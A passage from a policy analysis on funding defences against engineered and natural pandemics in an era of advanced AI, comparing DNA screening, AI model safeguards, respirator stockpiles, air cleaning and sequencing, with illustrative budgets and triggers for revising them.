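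Funders can test a network by adding harmless artificial sequences to some of its samples without telling the analysts. The test should include sequences that resemble nothing in the databases, and should measure how many the analysts find and how long they take. If the typical result still takes more than seven days at the end of 2027, a planner should assume the network gives almost no useful warning of fast-spreading diseases, though it might still be worth keeping for silent ones.

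The network should also report how many suspicious sequences remain unexplained after a week. If that number keeps growing, buying more sequencing will only add to the backlog, and the money should go to laboratory confirmation and follow-up sampling.

Testing the response is just as important. An organiser could send a health department a realistic warning on a Saturday, clearly marked as an exercise, and see who answers and what they are authorised to do. Britain rehearsed a pandemic caused by an invented virus in Exercise Pegasus and plans to publish the findings this winter. If no health department receiving CASPER's results has agreed in writing by the end of 2027 what it would do about an unknown sequence, a funder should pay to get that agreement before paying for another sampling site.

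## Combining the measures into a budget and revising it

No measure described so far would remove half of the risk by itself, so a funder has to combine several. The table compares the measures under the same two scenarios as before. In the first, transformative AI arrives early, risk follows the high risk path, and the vulnerable period ends after 2029. In the second, it arrives late, risk follows the middle path, and the period ends after 2036.

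| Measure | Starts working | Durability | Cost | Upkeep | Early arrival (points averted) | Late arrival (points averted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better DNA synthesis screening | 2028, fully from 2030 | Falls as AI and benchtop machines improve | About $50 million a year for specialists | Patches, new lists, regular tests | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Safeguards on closed AI models | Now | Until open-weight models catch up | Developers pay most of it | Constant | 0.40 | 0.25 |
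| 30 million respirators for the United States | 2028 | High | $300 million to $1.2 billion | New filters every five years or so | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Emergency air cleaning | 2028 | High | $300 million for dispensers, $5–10 million a year for research | Supply contracts and drills | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Clean air in ordinary buildings | 2029, fully from 2035 | High | Owners pay $300 to $2,000 a year per fixture or room | Lamps and filters | 0.03 | 0.68 |
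| Sequencing with an agreed response | 2028 | High while sampling continues | About $100 million a year | The same every year | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Vaccines and drugs are left out because their value depends too much on the pathogen for a single figure to be meaningful. The figures for model safeguards measure what the public would lose if developers dropped them, so extra spending on safeguards would add much less.

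The table alone isn't enough to decide what to buy first. If $50 million a year achieved the whole improvement in screening and AI arrived early, three years of funding would save about 7,000 lives worldwide at roughly $21,000 each, not counting what companies spend to comply. A $500 million mask stockpile would protect only Americans, saving around 300 lives in engineered pandemics and 3,200 in natural ones, at about $140,000 each. But these estimates are based on an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. In a pandemic deadly enough to keep power workers at home, cities could lose electricity and water without masks to protect those workers.

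### Prevention first or protection first

Prevention is cheap, can stop an attack before anyone falls ill, and protects every country at once. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a high-return, low-cost policy and puts funding for NIST first on its list. A RAND report from August 2026 also concentrates on stopping a release. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND report considers only disasters about ten times the scale of Covid-19 or worse, and proposes nine overlapping measures against them.

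Rules can only sometimes change as quickly as supporters of prevention say. Anthropic retrained a classifier in several weeks, but the American screening policy came out 15 months late and needs another 11 months to take full effect. The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone.

The case for putting physical defences first is that prevention fails if a single attack succeeds, and open-weight models give attackers more chances. Snyder-Beattie uses smallpox vaccine to show how much more defence can cost than attack. After September 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on enough doses for everyone, and he estimates that an attack could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less. But he thinks physical barriers give defenders an advantage. In his example, ten people are in ten connected boxes and an attacker infects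 the first. The defender may be unable to save that person but can wall off the other nine.

Gigi Gronvall holds a third view, which favours spending more on vaccines and hospitals. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives a technical reason for a similar view. Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, argues that AI lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't yet invent new ones from scratch. On this argument, the most important defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

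That is a good argument for research on known virus families, but it doesn't remove the need for masks. Snyder-Beattie points out that the Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks, less than half the time the most ambitious vaccine plan allows. An essay in Works in Progress compares pandemics to fires, which cities controlled mainly by means other than buying more fire engines. Somebody also has to pay for delivering vaccines, and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, says there is still no predictable source of money for large-scale use of countermeasures against an engineered threat.

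The two main camps disagree less than they seem to. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and told 80,000 Hours that most of his budget was going to it. A sensible compromise is to fund prevention first, then spend most of the budget on physical defences. Fifty million dollars a year would pay for five times today's screening workforce, and beyond that prevention would run short of qualified people. Masks, dispensers and sequencing can use hundreds of millions.

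### The four pillars plan so far

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four pillars: protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep society running until scientists can produce the medical countermeasures. His team thought the first three might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Claimed cost | Position in December 2026 |
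|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 30 million respirators for American critical workers | Under $500 million | No public count of respirators stored |
| Buildings | Tested instructions that make a room 1,000 times cleaner | $5–10 million a year | About 30 times in an early test |
| Detection | Recognise any new pathogen a month before most of the world is infected | Under about $100 million a year | A few dozen American sites, with results usually taking up to two weeks |

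Masks for one country would cost $500 million, two years of detection $200 million, and two years of research on clean rooms $20 million, for a total of $720 million. But the plan's full aim is to protect most of the world's critical workers. In the interview, Robert Wiblin suggested there might be a billion such workers, and masks for that many people would cost $10 billion even at $10 each.

The dates look much less realistic. The instructions for clean rooms could still be ready in time, because a small team could finish them in a year. The detection network will probably be faster by then but still mostly American. The respirators will probably be late. In a small sign of progress, a National Academies workshop agenda lists ProEquip, the group building the stockpile, alongside the people who manage stockpiles in Michigan, Tennessee and North Dakota.

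If all three pillars start working in 2029 instead of 2028, they lose about 42% of their combined value under early arrival and 5% under late arrival. A planner who expects AI early should therefore drop whatever is slowing the plan down, while one who expects it late can treat the deadline as a useful way to make people hurry.

Snyder-Beattie also says that much of the plan works only in theory, and that when he gave the interview he had never worn the mask for a full working week. He adds that the plan could fail if a pandemic coincided with a nuclear war or cyberattacks. Mirror bacteria might kill crops as well as people, so some planners also want large industrial countries to increase their food stocks by a quarter.

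### How the measures affect each other

Suppose two layers of defence each stop 80% of attacks. If they fail independently, 20% of attacks get past the first layer and a fifth of those get past the second, so 4% succeed. If the same attacks defeat both layers, 20% succeed and the second layer adds nothing. In between, the share that succeeds is

0.04 + 0.16*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures: 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of attacks succeed, three times as many as with independent layers.

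Layers often fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Imagine 80 amateurs and 20 experts, and suppose that DNA screening and AI safeguards each stop every amateur and no expert. Each layer stops 80% of attackers, but all 20 experts get past both. RAND's report sorts attackers into six types for a similar reason. As ScholarPeer explains, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which other governments have to deter.

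Two layers can also share a technical weakness. A disguised genetic sequence might get past both DNA screening and some of the software that searches sewage. Screening and respirators are a safer pair, because disguising a sequence doesn't help a particle get through a filter. Politics can also weaken several layers at once. An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) criticises the head of the US National Institutes of Health for co-writing a commentary that describes removing pandemic preparedness from the agency's three main priorities.

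Multiplying the shares of expected deaths that independent layers each leave gives the share they leave together. In a country with every measure fully working, screening leaves 75%, respirators 88%, sequencing 94%, emergency air cleaning 95% and clean buildings 80%. Together they leave 47%. Adding up the reductions would give 32%, which is too optimistic. Each measure prevents fewer deaths when others are in place. For example, respirators prevent 12% of expected deaths on their own, but only 9% of the original total once screening has prevented a quarter of them.

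Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could at least halve the risk of the worst catastrophes. Based on the guesses used here, respirators, sequencing and emergency air cleaning would together prevent only about 21% of expected deaths. Both estimates could be right, because a defence can keep society from collapsing even if many people still die.

Some measures are of little use without each other. If a virus spreads silently, masks stay in the warehouse until someone detects it, and detection achieves little if there are no masks to distribute. If detection and mask delivery each work 80% of the time, independently, both work only 64% of the time. A funder who has paid for one should therefore check the other before improving the first.

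A detection system is almost useless if people don't trust its alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that BioWatch, an American programme for detecting biological attacks on cities, lost trust because natural microbes kept setting it off. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that most of the technology for a strong defence exists but nobody has yet combined it into one system.

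Attackers can also switch routes. If better screening blocks 25% of the risk but 40% of the people it stops find another way to do the same harm, the net reduction is only 15%. Switching weakens physical defences less because they cover many routes at once. Someone who gives up on an airborne virus might turn to a chemical weapon, but chemicals don't spread from person to person.

Good defences may also deter some attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Deterrence works only if attackers know about the defences, so a government should publicise its mask stockpile but not reveal which DNA suppliers screen badly.

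### Three budgets under two beliefs

The next table gives illustrative budgets for three funders. "Early" means the funder puts the chance of early arrival at about 70%, and "late" means it puts that chance at about 20%. The philanthropist has $100 million to spend over two years and mainly wants to prevent catastrophes that could end civilisation. The government runs a country like the United States, has $3 billion for three years and also cares about natural pandemics. The AI company has $100 million for two years. The numbers are percentages of each budget.

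| Item | Philanthropist, early | Philanthropist, late | Government, early | Government, late | AI company, early | AI company, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing DNA suppliers and AI models | 15 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| DNA screening | 10 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI safeguards | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Respirators and their delivery | 45 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Emergency air cleaning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
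| Sequencing and agreed responses | 15 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Clean air in buildings | 5 | 25 | 8 | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| Vaccines, drugs and hospitals | 0 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

A philanthropist who expects AI early can buy 1.8 million masks at $25 each. That is only 6% of the American target, but it would cover the critical workers of a country of about 15 million people. Protecting all the critical workers in one small country may be better than protecting a few of them in a large one, because a power station can't run if only 6% of its staff have masks. A philanthropist who expects AI late should spend less on masks, and most of that on developing the $10 model and persuading governments to buy it. The money saved can pay for infection trials of far-UVC and work on benchtop DNA machines.

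In the early budget, the government buys 30 million masks at $25 each and sets aside $150 million for delivery and drills. In the late budget, it waits for the $10 model, which halves the combined cost of masks, delivery and drills. Sequencing gets $220 million a year in both budgets, enough for the existing sewage network and the proposed airport system. Vaccines get a larger share in the late budget because factories and trial networks take years to build.

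For the AI company, the kind of safeguard matters more than the amount spent. If it expects transformative AI soon, it should improve its classifiers and monitoring. If not, it should put much of the money into filtering dangerous material out of training data and helping open-weight developers do the same. It would spend the vaccine money on vetting researchers quickly and giving them access to its best models. Its first masks could go to staff at its own data centres and at the power stations that supply them.

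Testing, DNA screening, respirators and sequencing stay in all six budgets. Testing is cheap and shows whether other spending is working. Almost nobody now works full-time posing as an attacker to test DNA suppliers and AI companies, and some planners want a permanent team to start by mid-2027. Screening is worth having under either AI arrival date. Respirators and sequencing could help within about a year, and could also help in natural pandemics. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called preparations that help across many threats "no-regret".

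The arrival date of transformative AI affects how much money each intervention gets more than which interventions are on the list. A funder who puts the chance of early arrival near 45% could start with the average of the early and late columns. Even in their early budgets, the philanthropist and the government keep some money for clean buildings so that the long-term safety studies can start.

### Finding the people

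About 160 people worldwide work full-time on preventing biological catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival, according to a count by one of Snyder-Beattie's colleagues. At $200,000 each, they would cost $32 million a year, far less than the masks. Only about ten people work full-time on policy for mirror life, and at the time of Snyder-Beattie's interview nobody was working full-time on turning homes into clean rooms.

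A shortage of people can delay spending even when there is plenty of money. Snyder-Beattie says his team usually starts a project itself, learns what the work involves and then recruits someone to lead it. Very few of its grants come from applications. Before choosing a mask, a philanthropist with $45 million for masks should hire someone who has run a factory or a delivery network.

Ajeya Cotra thinks some of these people should come from AI safety. She recommends the move especially to engineers and physical scientists, and to people who want technical problems with clear feedback but aren't suited to machine-learning research. AI safety has more than 200 organisations, and if one person moved to biosecurity from a quarter of them, the biosecurity group would grow by almost a third.

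Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that comparing the chances of extinction ignores how much AI could affect the quality of the future. Cotra replied that someone who finds this persuasive and is well suited to such work has good reason to stay in AI. But most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where she thinks the comparison with biosecurity is fair.

Another critic, David Thorstad, said there was little evidence that biology could cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie cited mirror life in reply. Nobody can test that example, so Thorstad's doubt is a reason to be cautious about moving people solely to prevent extinction. His doubt matters less for respirators or sequencing, which a government could justify by the threat of natural pandemics alone.

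Funders who expect transformative AI soon need people who already have experience. Those who expect it late can also pay for fellowships and degrees, since a student who starts in 2027 could still have many useful years of work before it arrives. Governments also have no single official in charge. The Federation of American Scientists reports that responsibility for AI and biology is split between agencies, levels of government and private companies. Naming one person to run both the alarm and the mask deliveries would cost almost nothing.

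### Evidence that should change the budget

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Budgets need triggers too, because people who run a programme can always find a reason to continue it. A useful trigger pairs an observation with a specific change in spending.

| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| About 25% of novices succeed in a laboratory trial with AI, compared with 5% without it | Increase the whole budget and bring forward mask purchases |
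| The open-weight gap in biology shrinks from six months to two | Move money from closed-model safeguards to data filtering and physical defences |
| The gap grows to a year | Spend more on keeping closed models secure and on getting them to defenders |
| The United States and Europe pass binding screening laws | Move campaign money to enforcement and benchtop machines |
| A tested respirator costs $10 | Cover more workers or more countries |
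| Forecasts of AI's arrival move by several years and stay there for six months | Shift new spending towards the other column |

A trial showing large uplift is mainly a reason to spend more. If the risk in every year is twice as high as previously estimated, nearly every measure is worth twice as much, and their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes if the extra risk comes sooner, because a measure that starts in 2030 can't reduce the risk in 2028.

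By contrast, a change in the open-weight gap affects safeguards on closed models much more than the other items. Under early arrival, these safeguards would avert about 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.40 if the gap were two months, and 0.80 if it were a year.

A binding screening law would reduce the danger from attacks, so every other defence against them would become a little less valuable. The law would not affect natural pandemics, so a government should keep most of its respirators and sequencing. A fall in the price of masks is easier to account for, since the $750 million that buys 30 million masks at $25 each would buy 75 million at $10.

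Published evidence tends to be out of date. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 came out in 2024 and tested AI models created in 2022. A funder should therefore pay for a new laboratory trial every year and should not be too reassured when an old model fails to help novices.

Outsiders also can't see some of the most important evidence. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that only a few people in government know whether more terrorists have been trying to obtain biological weapons. Officials could publish a short statement each year on whether attempts have become more common, without describing any of them.

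Funders can act before better evidence arrives and still leave room to change their minds. A government could order ten million masks now and decide every six months whether to order another ten million. If a cheaper model passed its tests, the government could switch to it in the next order, and the first ten million workers would already have masks.
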